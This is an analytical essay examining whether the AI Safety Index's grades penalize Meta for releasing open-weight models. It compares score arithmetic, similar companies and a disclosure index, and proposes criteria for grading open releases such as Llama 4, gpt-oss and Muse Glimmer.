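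They also disagree about how many points a company should lose for releasing a model that is no more dangerous than one already public. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk of weapons misuse from Claude Opus 4, which it kept closed. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open R1 model outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July, though these don't measure the same dangers. If R1 had been as dangerous as Opus 4, DeepSeek would lose points for publishing it under a strict marginal-risk standard, but the next company to publish an equally dangerous model would lose almost none. If graders instead judged each model by the harm it could do, both companies would lose points, even though the second release might have added very little risk.

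## How much of Meta's grade openness can explain

A penalty for open release of a tenth of a point would hardly change what Meta's grades mean, but if it were a full point, a closed company with the same habits could have finished level with Google DeepMind. Nobody outside the panel can measure the penalty directly because the individual grades are confidential, but the published domain scores limit how large it could have been. Meta's switch to a closed flagship model, the grades of other open-weight companies and a separate index of disclosure allow rougher checks.

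### The arithmetic for December 2025

Any penalty for open release should have been largest in December 2025, when Meta's flagship was Llama 4, which anyone could download. In that month's scorecard, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 1.10 and third-place Google DeepMind 2.08, a gap of 0.98.

The one direct penalty, the fine-tuning indicator, was one of seven indicators in the current harms domain, which made up a sixth of the overall score. If the seven were weighted equally, the indicator would be worth 1/42 of the total. Raising Meta from an F to an A on it would have added about 0.10 grade points (4 × 1/42), bringing Meta's score to 1.20, which is still a D.

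Meta's rank would have changed more than its grade because scores in the middle of the field were so close, though a move of one or two places there means very little. Meta finished sixth, just behind xAI at 1.17 and Z.ai at 1.12, so an extra 0.10 would have put it fourth. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also had open flagships without tamper-resistant safeguards, so a fair comparison would remove the penalty for all three companies. Z.ai would then have about 1.22, and Meta would come fifth.

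Equal weights are an assumption made for convenience, since reviewers choose their own weights. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute to take the benchmark results "with a grain of salt", because the tests are narrow and companies sometimes game them. A reviewer who ignored all four benchmarks would grade only fine-tuning, watermarking and privacy. Fine-tuning would then count for a third of the domain, and raising it from F to A would add 0.22 to Meta's overall score.

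The number of reviewers also matters. Each domain needed at least three, and current harms may have had only three. All eight companies' scores in that domain are possible averages of three letter grades. (Meta's 1.33 could be a D, a D+ and a C-.) Only about a third of two-decimal scores are, so this would be a surprising coincidence with most larger panels, though six or seven reviewers would also fit. If there were three, one who strongly disapproved of open release could have noticeably lowered Meta's score. If that reviewer had given Meta an F instead of a B purely for openness, Meta would have lost a full point in the domain and 0.17 overall.

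None of this includes the indirect penalties on watermarking, risk treatment (one of four indicators for safety frameworks) and incident reporting (one of ten for information sharing). The table below adds them, along with deliberately extreme cases. Indicators within a domain have equal weights except in the second row.

| Change to Meta's December 2025 grades | Points added | New score | Gap to Google DeepMind |
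|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from F to A | 0.10 | 1.20 (D) | 0.88 |
| The same, if reviewers ignored the benchmarks | 0.22 | 1.32 (D+) | 0.76 |
| Current harms raised to Anthropic's 2.43, the best in the domain | 0.18 | 1.28 (D) | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning, watermarking, risk treatment and incident reporting all from F to A | 0.42 | 1.52 (D+) | 0.56 |
| The whole current-harms domain raised to an A | 0.44 | 1.54 (D+) | 0.54 |
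| The same, plus risk treatment and incident reporting from F to A | 0.68 | 1.78 (C-) | 0.30 |

The last three rows raise Meta's grades far too much. Moving an indicator from F to A assumes that Meta lost every available point because of openness, but Meta already had some credit on most of these indicators. For example, it labelled and watermarked realistic images, and SaferAI gave its framework 20% for risk treatment. An A in current harms also means "no meaningful safety failures", and no company came close to that. Even in the most extreme case, Meta is still 0.30 behind Google DeepMind.

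A smaller penalty could still have lowered Meta's grade by one step. Meta needed another 0.20 for a D+, and the fine-tuning indicator alone could account for that if reviewers counted it as about 30% of the domain grade. That share is plausible for a reviewer who thinks publishing a model's weights makes every other safeguard optional. It is much harder to argue that openness kept Meta out of the C range, which starts at 1.7, because even a perfect grade in current harms would not have been enough.

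Most of the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind came from other domains. Risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 2.68 and Meta 1.18, accounts for about 26% of the overall gap. Safety frameworks account for 14% and current harms for 13%. The remaining 47% comes from existential safety, governance and information sharing. The safety frameworks portion is the most debatable, because SaferAI had rated Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, but that disagreement is about how to read the two documents and isn't evidence of an openness penalty.

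### Llama 4 and Gemini on the same indicators

Google DeepMind's flagship in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had almost the same safety benchmark results as Llama 4 Maverick, the version of Llama 4 that the Future of Life Institute assessed. Google DeepMind and Meta therefore come close to a controlled comparison on current harms.

| Indicator | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Meta (Llama 4 Maverick) |
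|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| HELM AIR (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks (lower is better) | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Flagship weights protected | Flagship weights released without tamper-resistant safeguards |
| Watermarking | Text and images | Images from its assistant only |
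| Privacy | Trains on user data by default; customers cannot host the flagship | Trains on user data by default; customers can host the flagship |
| Domain score | 2.10 | 1.33 |

HELM Safety combines five tests of how a model handles violent, fraudulent or discriminatory requests, among others. HELM AIR measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, across 314 categories of risk. TrustLLM covers traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the Center for AI Safety's collection includes a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. The two models scored nearly the same on all four.

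Yet Meta's domain score was 0.77 lower. Fine-tuning and watermarking are the most likely explanations, since privacy, if anything, favoured Meta. The gap is the best evidence in the published scores that reviewers took points off for open release. If openness explained the entire 0.77, it lowered Meta's overall score by about 0.13, close to the 0.10 from the equal-weights calculation.

The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 0.77 must be for watermarking. Reviewers praised Google's watermarks, while Meta had none even for its own assistant's text, so openness explains only part of what Meta lost on watermarking. Reviewers may also have considered things they knew about either company that weren't in the grading sheets.

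DeepSeek's result also suggests that openness explains only part of Meta's grade. Like Meta, DeepSeek had published its flagship's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. It also refused far fewer harmful requests on HELM AIR, scoring 0.48 to Meta's 0.71. Yet reviewers gave DeepSeek 1.67 for current harms, 0.34 more than Meta and only 0.10 less than OpenAI, whose flagship was closed and had the best results on both HELM benchmarks. DeepSeek did have the advantage of following China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Whatever the full explanation, the fine-tuning indicator can't account for the gap between Meta and DeepSeek, which was nearly half the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

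In the December entries, the staff also treated companies fairly evenly on fine-tuning. They recorded that the smaller open models from OpenAI and Google had no tamper-resistant safeguards, as they did for Meta's. They did not leave this out for OpenAI and Google until the 2026 edition, when Meta's flagship was already closed, so the omission can't have lowered Meta's grade in the Llama years.

### After Meta's flagship closed

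Meta's current-harms grade fell from D+ (1.33 points) to D- (between 0.7 and 1.0 points) when the company moved to Muse Spark, whose weights the Future of Life Institute recorded as protected in July 2026. If the fine-tuning indicator had been keeping the grade down, the move should have raised it.

Of the seven other companies in both editions, only DeepSeek also fell in current harms. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba improved, and Google DeepMind and xAI kept their letter grades, so the domain had not simply become harder for everyone. Z.ai rose from a D to a C- while still publishing its flagship model's weights. That put it a full letter above Meta in July, in the only domain with an indicator about open release.

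This looks like strong evidence against the complaint, but too much else changed between the two editions:

- The two new indicators, on incidents and military use, cut fine-tuning's share of the domain from 14% to 11% with equal weights, and brought in the New Mexico verdict and the chatbot allegations.
- Muse Spark's benchmark results were missing. In December Llama 4's results had been Meta's best evidence in the domain, since they put it level with Google DeepMind.
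- Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined. If only about three people grade current harms, one replacement could shift a company's score by several tenths of a point.
- Meta's earlier open releases still counted against it to some extent.

A moderate openness penalty could therefore have disappeared unnoticed. With nine equally weighted indicators, going from an F to an A on fine-tuning would have added 0.44 to Meta's domain score. Everything else would then have had to lower the score by about 0.8 to 1.1 points to produce the actual result. A jury verdict, damaging court filings and the loss of four decent benchmark results could plausibly have done that. The comparison shows that other evidence affected Meta's grade more than the release of its flagship did, but release may still have lowered the grade.

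Closing the flagship may also have helped Meta in other domains, where its grades mostly rose. It most likely helped in safety frameworks, because a company that keeps its weights can promise safeguards such as monitoring. Meta's grade there rose from D+ to C-. Its score was 1.62 in December, and a C- covers scores from 1.7 to just under 2.0, so it gained at most 0.38, which would add about 0.06 to its overall score. Some of that gain may have come from Meta rewriting its entire framework in the meantime. A large hidden benefit from closing the weights is therefore unlikely.

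Meta's return to open release in August 2026 could provide a better test. If a later edition assesses an open Meta flagship, and the review panel and Meta's policies and incident record stay roughly as they were in July, a drop in Meta's grade would be easier to attribute to openness. A drop in only the current harms grade would be especially informative.

### Companies with open and closed flagships

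In December 2025 the five companies with closed flagships averaged 1.84, and the three with open flagships (Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek) averaged 1.08. This gap is weak evidence that the scorecard penalizes open release, because the closed group includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which led in almost everything. If keeping weights private earned many points by itself, it should also have helped xAI and Alibaba, the other two closed companies.

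| Average score, December 2025 | All five closed companies | xAI and Alibaba only | Three open companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.84 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Risk assessment | 2.21 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Current harms | 1.66 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Outside the top three, open and closed companies had practically the same overall average, and the open ones did better in current harms. Much of that lead is due to xAI, counted here as closed, which scored 0.57 in the domain. Its model Grok 4 had the lowest HELM AIR result of the eight, refusing 40% of the requests it should have refused.

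By July 2026 Meta had moved to the closed group and Mistral had joined the Index with an open flagship. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades to the five companies that finished below Meta:

| July 2026 | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral | Alibaba | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Published safety framework | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Answered the survey | Yes | No | No | No | No |
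| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Current harms | C- | D- | F | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | F | D- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D- | D | D |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The open companies now averaged 0.56 and the two closed ones 0.76. A modest openness penalty could produce a gap of 0.20, but Mistral accounts for more than half of it. Without Mistral, the open companies would average about 0.68.

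#### Two pairs of similar companies

Z.ai and Alibaba make a better comparison than these averages. Both are Chinese, so they work under the same rules on labelling and incident reporting, and neither had published a safety framework. Z.ai released the weights of its flagship model, while Alibaba did not. In July 2026 they received the same letter grade in five of the six domains, including current harms, and their overall scores differed by 0.01.

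The match isn't perfect. Alibaba also publishes the weights of many less capable Qwen models without tamper-resistant safeguards, so a reviewer could have marked both companies down. Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not, which may have made up for a small penalty. Their benchmark results also differed. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the edition's highest HELM AIR score, 0.94, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. Benchmarks like this one test a model as its developer released it, before anyone has removed its refusals, so an open-weight company can do as well on them as a closed one even though its safeguards may not last.

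DeepSeek and Alibaba were even more alike in December 2025, since neither had a framework or answered the survey. DeepSeek, the open company, scored 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. They tied on risk assessment and safety frameworks, and DeepSeek was 0.24 ahead on current harms. By July, DeepSeek had dropped to 0.47 and Alibaba to 0.87. DeepSeek's flagship was open both times, so openness can't explain its fall. Reviewers gave other reasons for the gap, such as DeepSeek's poor benchmark results and Alibaba's dedicated safety team.

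A comparison of any single pair of companies is weak evidence, because the gap between these two went from 0.04 in one direction to 0.40 in the other within about seven months. Changes of this size could easily hide a penalty of 0.1 or 0.2, but a penalty close to the full 0.98 gap between Meta and Google DeepMind would be much harder to miss.

#### Frameworks and surveys

Missing safety frameworks explain much of what might look like a penalty on openness. In December 2025, Meta was the only company with an open flagship that had published a framework. It scored 1.62 for safety frameworks, slightly above xAI, which had a framework and a closed flagship and scored 1.50. Among the companies without a framework, Alibaba and DeepSeek both scored 0.55 and Z.ai scored 0.88. Every company with a framework scored far higher than those without one, and neither group showed a consistent difference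 between open and closed companies.

All three open companies in the July 2026 edition lacked a framework, which makes it harder to tell whether openness or the missing framework explains their grades. Alibaba, the only closed company without a framework, received the same D- as Z.ai. Open-weight developers can publish frameworks, as Meta had already shown, so a low grade for lacking one penalizes a company for not writing it.

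As with Meta, unanswered surveys explain little here. Z.ai's score fell even though it answered the survey both times, and in December it got the same C- for information sharing as DeepSeek, which had not answered. xAI's score fell when it stopped answering, but reviewers had serious complaints about it unrelated to the survey, including the use of Grok to make sexualized images of minors.

Comparisons across companies are also hard to interpret because a company's decision to publish its weights may reflect how seriously it takes severe risks. If companies that worry less about such risks are both more willing to release weights and less likely to write frameworks, open companies would get lower grades even from reviewers who ignored whether weights were released. The Institute's criticism of Mistral for downplaying frontier risks fits this pattern. The low grades of open companies as a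 group are therefore weak evidence of bias. The close matches between similar open and closed companies are somewhat better evidence that any bias is small.

No open-weight company in either edition had a safety programme comparable to Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. Reviewers might give a company with such a programme a lower grade for releasing open weights, but that penalty would be hard to see now because the open companies already get Fs in most domains, which leaves little room for further deductions. Meta in December 2025 is a somewhat better test because it had a framework and reasonable benchmark results, and the comparison with Google DeepMind suggests a penalty of roughly a tenth of a point.

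### Meta on an index of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this problem because its graders look only at disclosure and have no reason to penalize published weights. If Meta's low grades came mainly from safety experts who dislike open release, Meta should score much better on this index.

Meta did badly on the parts of the index that cover how a company built its model. Stanford CRFM graded Llama 4 for the December 2025 edition, and Meta earned 7 points on the 27 items that run from acquiring training data to carbon emissions. It received credit for describing how it acquires data, naming its web crawler, saying which of its products supply user data and telling users about this. It also disclosed the amount of training data (22 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and other data, for Maverick), the owner of the computers and the carbon emissions.

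Meta disclosed nothing that earned credit on the other data items. It did not name its main public datasets or the companies that license data to it. It also did not say how it filtered the data, which languages the data contained, or where the people who wrote and labelled examples worked and what they earned. None of this depends on how a company releases its model, and someone who downloads Llama 4's weights can't work out from them whom Meta paid to label its data.

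Meta calls its models open source, but the graders marked it down on one item for too little openness. The item covers whether outsiders could replicate the training data, and its conditions come from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A developer has to list all the publicly available training data and all the data that others could obtain from third parties, and say where to get it. Meta provided neither list.

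Meta lost some points more because the grading was strict than because it was secretive. On five items, it gave part of the information but not in the required form. For example, it reported that training took 7.38 million hours on graphics processors that drew up to 700 watts each, but got no point for energy use because watts measure power, not energy. Readers could multiply the two figures to get a rough estimate of about 5,200 megawatt-hours. If graders had accepted all five partial answers, Meta would have had 12 points out of 27, still less than half.

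Disclosure also fell across the industry, from an average of 58 points to 40, according to Exame's report on the same edition, so Meta was not unusual in saying little. And knowing where a company got its training data reveals little about how well it tests for bioweapons risk. But these results do support the D- that Meta received for information sharing in the AI Safety Index that same month. University researchers with different criteria, and no reason to punish open release, also found that Meta had published its model while saying little about how it made it.

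## How open release could be graded on practice

A scorecard could grade how a company publishes weights, rather than deducting a fixed amount for open release or ignoring release altogether. A fixed deduction gives a developer no credit for releasing a model carefully. Graders who ignore release can't distinguish a company that first tested a retrained version of its model from one that only uploaded the weights.

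### Credit for a plan

The fix that readers of AI Lab Watch worked out in 2024 is a good starting point. A lab would get credit for a measure that is already in place, or for a credible plan to introduce it at a stated level of danger.

A company that publishes a weak model's weights under such a plan would get credit now, but would lose that credit if it later published the weights of a model above the stated level. A closed company with an equally weak model and the same plan would get the same credit, so open and closed developers would be graded equally until their models became dangerous.

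Companies could earn these points with promises alone, so a grader should ask for demonstrations where possible. The commenter who raised this worry suggested that a server that had withstood well-funded professional hackers would be partial evidence that a company can secure its weights. Identity checks are easier to demonstrate because a company can run them on one product before it needs them on others.

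In the risk-assessment domain of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute already asks reviewers to focus on assessments a company has carried out rather than on its stated commitments. Once there is an open release to examine, a grader could similarly focus on what the company did rather than what it planned. Before that, a plan might earn partial credit.

The date of a promise matters too. Meta replaced its rule for high-risk models the day before it released Muse Spark. A grader could count only danger levels that a company had published several months before a release, then check whether the company kept to them. Outsiders can check this more easily for an open release than they can check most safety promises, because they know when the release happened and can test the model themselves.

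The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a precedent for adjusting expectations to the kind of release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that misuse of an open-weight model is hard to monitor. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the businesses that build on the model.

### Six practices a grader could check

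A short list drawn from the proposals for safer open release might look like this:

- The developer tests a version of the model altered to behave as badly as possible, and publishes the results.
- Experts outside the company review the design of those tests and the developer's account of them.
- The developer removes hazardous material from the training data, says what kinds it removed, and measures whether the model knows less as a result.
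- Vetted outsiders get access first, and the developer opens the weights to everyone only after dealing with what they find.
- The developer publishes, in advance, a level of danger above which it will keep weights closed.
- After release, the developer collects reports of faults and misuse, publishes corrections, and revises its risk assessment when new evidence contradicts it.

All of these leave evidence a grader can look for, such as a test report, a named reviewer or a date, and none requires the developer to control copies on other people's computers.

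These practices probably shouldn't count equally. Testing an altered version matters most, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can make one. Outside review comes next, since the developer has an interest in finding its own model safe. Removing hazardous training data deserves less weight because it seems to work for specialist biology but may not help with hacking. Staged release mainly delays the final step, but the delay is still useful because nobody can reverse that step.

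The list leaves out licence terms, which are easy to check but hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. A ban on misuse may help a company in court, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

### Llama 4, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4 and a year after OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta trained this fairly small model, which has about 30 billion weights, to imitate Muse Spark. It runs on a well-equipped home computer and is meant for agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Meta describes the model's testing in a model card, the document developers publish with a model. The version used here is Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*.

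| Practice | Llama 4 (April 2025) | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a version altered to behave badly | No results published | Yes, for biology and hacking | Not described in the model card, which reports other tests on chemistry and biology |
| Outside review of those tests | Too little disclosed to tell | Yes, of the method | Not described in the model card |
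| Removal of hazardous training data | Filtering not explained | Tried, with little effect | Not described in the model card |
| Staged release | No, weights public at launch | No, weights public at launch | Not described in the model card |
| Published level above which weights stay closed | Yes, but only for models ahead of all existing ones | Partly: OpenAI tested the model against its general "High" danger level | Yes, though Meta says the model falls outside the framework |
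| Follow-up after release | Bug bounty for privacy and security problems | Prize contest for finding new flaws | Corrected files and a page for bug reports |

#### Llama 4

Meta's model card for Llama 4 briefly describes tests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but Meta never published an assessment of the model against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues add that the framework at the time included no commitment to publish one. Meta therefore broke no promise, and a grade based only on whether a company follows its own rules would not penalize this lack of disclosure.

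The framework's rule against releasing high-risk models didn't apply to Llama 4, which was not ahead of existing models. A grader could give Meta some credit for having the rule and none for applying it.

#### gpt-oss

OpenAI did the most on the first two practices. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but the researchers did not think it advanced the frontier much.

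OpenAI also had outside experts review the method before release and changed some of its tests and reporting in response. This is close to the independent review that the AI Safety Index's staff could not find at any company in 2026, though the experts reviewed only tests on one model, not OpenAI's safety work as a whole.

The release was weaker in other ways. Filtering the training data seems to have made little difference, and OpenAI released the weights to everyone at once. The worst-case tests covered only the attacks OpenAI could think of and had the resources to try in 2025. Someone with better methods or more computing power could later elicit more capability from the same weights.

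#### Muse Glimmer

Meta says in the model card that Muse Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under its April 2026 framework, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework therefore didn't require an assessment, but Meta carried one out "as a matter of prudence". It rated the risk moderate or lower in all three areas: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control.

Meta ran new tests only for the first area. It used six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving to compare Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and with the much larger open model Kimi K3. Glimmer scored higher than both models of similar size on two benchmarks and lower than Kimi K3 on all six. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. It also tested the obstacles that would stop a real attacker,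 and these tests led to the same rating.

This is a reasonable marginal-risk argument for a small model. It is much easier to check than anything Meta published about Llama 4, because anyone can download all four models and repeat the public benchmarks. But if Kimi K3 turned out to be dangerous, it would be less reassuring that the small model is somewhat weaker.

Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ratings. But Meta rated Muse Spark while preparing a closed release, and under its framework testers assess a model with the tools available in its proposed deployment. People who download Glimmer can retrain it and connect it to any tools they like. A weaker model in an attacker's hands isn't always safer than a stronger one behind Meta's filters. Glimmer may well be safe on both counts, but a grader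 who wanted evidence about the open version would give only partial credit for an inference from Muse Spark's closed release.

The tests for everyday harms have a related problem, because Meta says it ran them on systems that combined Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs. Meta recommends that businesses add similar protections, but someone running the model at home can leave them off. The tests are useful to a bank choosing a model for its customers, but they provide little evidence about deliberate misuse.

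Besides the model card, Meta refers readers to a longer evaluation report and, for its methods, to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. These reports may describe some of the practices missing from the card, so a grader should check them before marking those practices as failures. Meta says, for example, that Muse Spark's protections included filtering its training data. Glimmer learned partly by imitating Muse Spark, so it may have benefited from that filtering. This would need testing, because without safeguards Muse Spark still reached Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

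The card also gives an example of follow-up after release. Early copies of Glimmer's files had a fault that could give the model conflicting instructions about how much to reason. Meta fixed it and told people who had the old files to download them again. That page alone recorded nearly 137,000 downloads in a month, and anyone who has the old files and missed the notice still has the fault. The fault was minor, but Meta would also have to correct a safety problem by publishing new files and asking people to download them.

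Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Glimmer a higher openness score than Llama 4 Maverick because Meta had explained more of its methods and used a more permissive licence. A safety grader might welcome the fuller explanation but be indifferent to the licence, or slightly prefer Llama 4's.

### What the AI Safety Index did with the first two

In December 2025, the Index assessed Meta on Llama 4 and gave it a D for risk assessment. That grade fits the thin published evidence, and a grader using the six practices would probably not have given a higher one.

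The Future of Life Institute's Index grades risk assessment on flagship models, and OpenAI's were closed. Worst-case tests on gpt-oss therefore had no obvious place in the Index, even though they are among the best examples of the practice.

On the fine-tuning indicator, the December entries for Llama 4 and gpt-oss contained the same criticism, the lack of tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI's extra testing didn't address it, because tests don't make safeguards harder to remove. A company that reads the Index closely would have little reason to copy that testing.

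The Institute could fix much of this without designing a new domain. It could apply the existing risk-assessment indicators to each company's most capable open-weight model as well as to its flagship. It would then grade two models each from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a careless open release would be visible even if the company's closed flagship scored well.

### What such a criterion would miss

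It is easier to check whether a developer follows a practice than how well it does so. A developer could put little effort into its worst-case tests, find nothing alarming and still get credit for running them. Outside review reduces this problem if the reviewers can publish their criticisms. Open weights also help because other researchers can retrain the model after release and see whether the developer underestimated it, although by then attackers have the model too.

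A company's definitions can also exempt a release from its safety framework. Glimmer fell outside Meta's framework because Meta already had a more capable model. As its closed models improve, Meta could release increasingly capable open models that still don't count as frontier, unless they exceed the framework's limit on computing power. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, but the definition didn't require it to. Graders would do better to apply the six practices to any open model above a capability level they choose themselves.

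Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to release openly, and point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If graders accept each company's own threshold, the company with the loosest one faces the easiest test. If graders set their own threshold, they have to defend it, which reopens the argument over marginal risk.

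Grading release practices could bring back the openness penalty in another form. If Anthropic published no weights, it would have no release practices to grade, and the simplest approach would be to leave the criterion out of its average. An open-weight company would then face an extra test that a closed company could avoid, and its overall score would fall whenever it did worse on release than its average on the other criteria. One remedy is to grade closed models on an equally demanding criterion, covering areas such as rollback, monitoring and weight security, so that every company has the same number of points at stake.

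### The effect on Meta's grade

To estimate the effect, suppose a release earns one point for each practice it meets and half a point for a partial effort. By a generous reading of the table, Llama 4 gets 1 out of 6, with half a point each for its threshold and its bug bounty. Glimmer gets 2, with one point for its published threshold and half a point each for its tests and follow-up. OpenAI's gpt-oss gets 3.5. On the Index's four-point scale, these scores are about 0.67, 1.33 and 2.33.

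Replacing the fine-tuning indicator with this one would hardly have changed Meta's overall score of 1.10 in December 2025. If Meta had an F on fine-tuning and all indicators in the domain counted equally, a score of 0.67 on the new indicator would have added less than 0.02. Even the score for a release as well prepared as gpt-oss would have added only about 0.06.

A separate domain for release practices, with the same weight as the existing six, would matter more:

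| Meta's score with a seventh domain | Release score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, graded on Llama 4 | 0.67 | 1.10 (D) | 1.04 (D) |
| July 2026, if graded on Glimmer | 1.33 | 1.32 (D+) | 1.32 (D+) |
| July 2026, with practices as good as for gpt-oss | 2.33 | 1.32 (D+) | 1.46 (D+) |
| July 2026, with an A for release | 4.00 | 1.32 (D+) | 1.70 (C-) |

The July rows are hypothetical because Glimmer came out after the Institute had stopped collecting evidence. A stricter grader who gave Glimmer only 1 point would lower Meta's score to 1.23, a D. A grader who found more in Meta's longer report and gave Glimmer 3 points would raise Meta's score to 1.42.

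On these figures, Meta would gain little from a fairer criterion. In its Llama years, it would have avoided a small penalty for publishing weights but received a similar one for publishing them with so little evidence. Z.ai, which gave vetted security partners early access to GLM-5.3, might gain more. For Meta, the criterion would mainly provide something it could improve without closing its models.

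### Muse Spark Open

Meta's next open release is a harder case than any of these three. On 15 October 2026, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion weights, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The model is about 27 times the size of Glimmer, though two high-end desktop computers can run it. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta had declined to release Muse Spark's weights earlier in the year, citing safety concerns.

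According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model passed release criteria drawn from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The extra training should help ordinary users, but it would earn little credit as protection against a determined attacker, who can probably train it away. A grader would want to see the release criteria and the model's results after someone had deliberately retrained it.

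Those results matter more here than they did for Glimmer, because Meta rated the original Muse Spark as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The open version may contain less knowledge of these subjects, or further testing may have shown that the first rating was too cautious. Either explanation could justify the release, and Meta could give one in the public report it promised in its April framework for each frontier release, open or closed. Meta says each report will cover test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision, and will explain any redactions as far as it safely can.

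Meta could argue that Muse Spark Open, like Glimmer, is no longer a frontier model, because it recently launched a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said it generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. But the framework separately requires an updated report when a model goes from closed to open, and an exemption based on Muse Wonder would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

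Meta has also promised more oversight of such decisions. In August Zuckerberg said that its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That would address one of the Index reviewers' criticisms, that Meta gave its board no power over releases. Graders could reasonably give some credit for the promise now, and more if the board publishes its review of Muse Spark Open.
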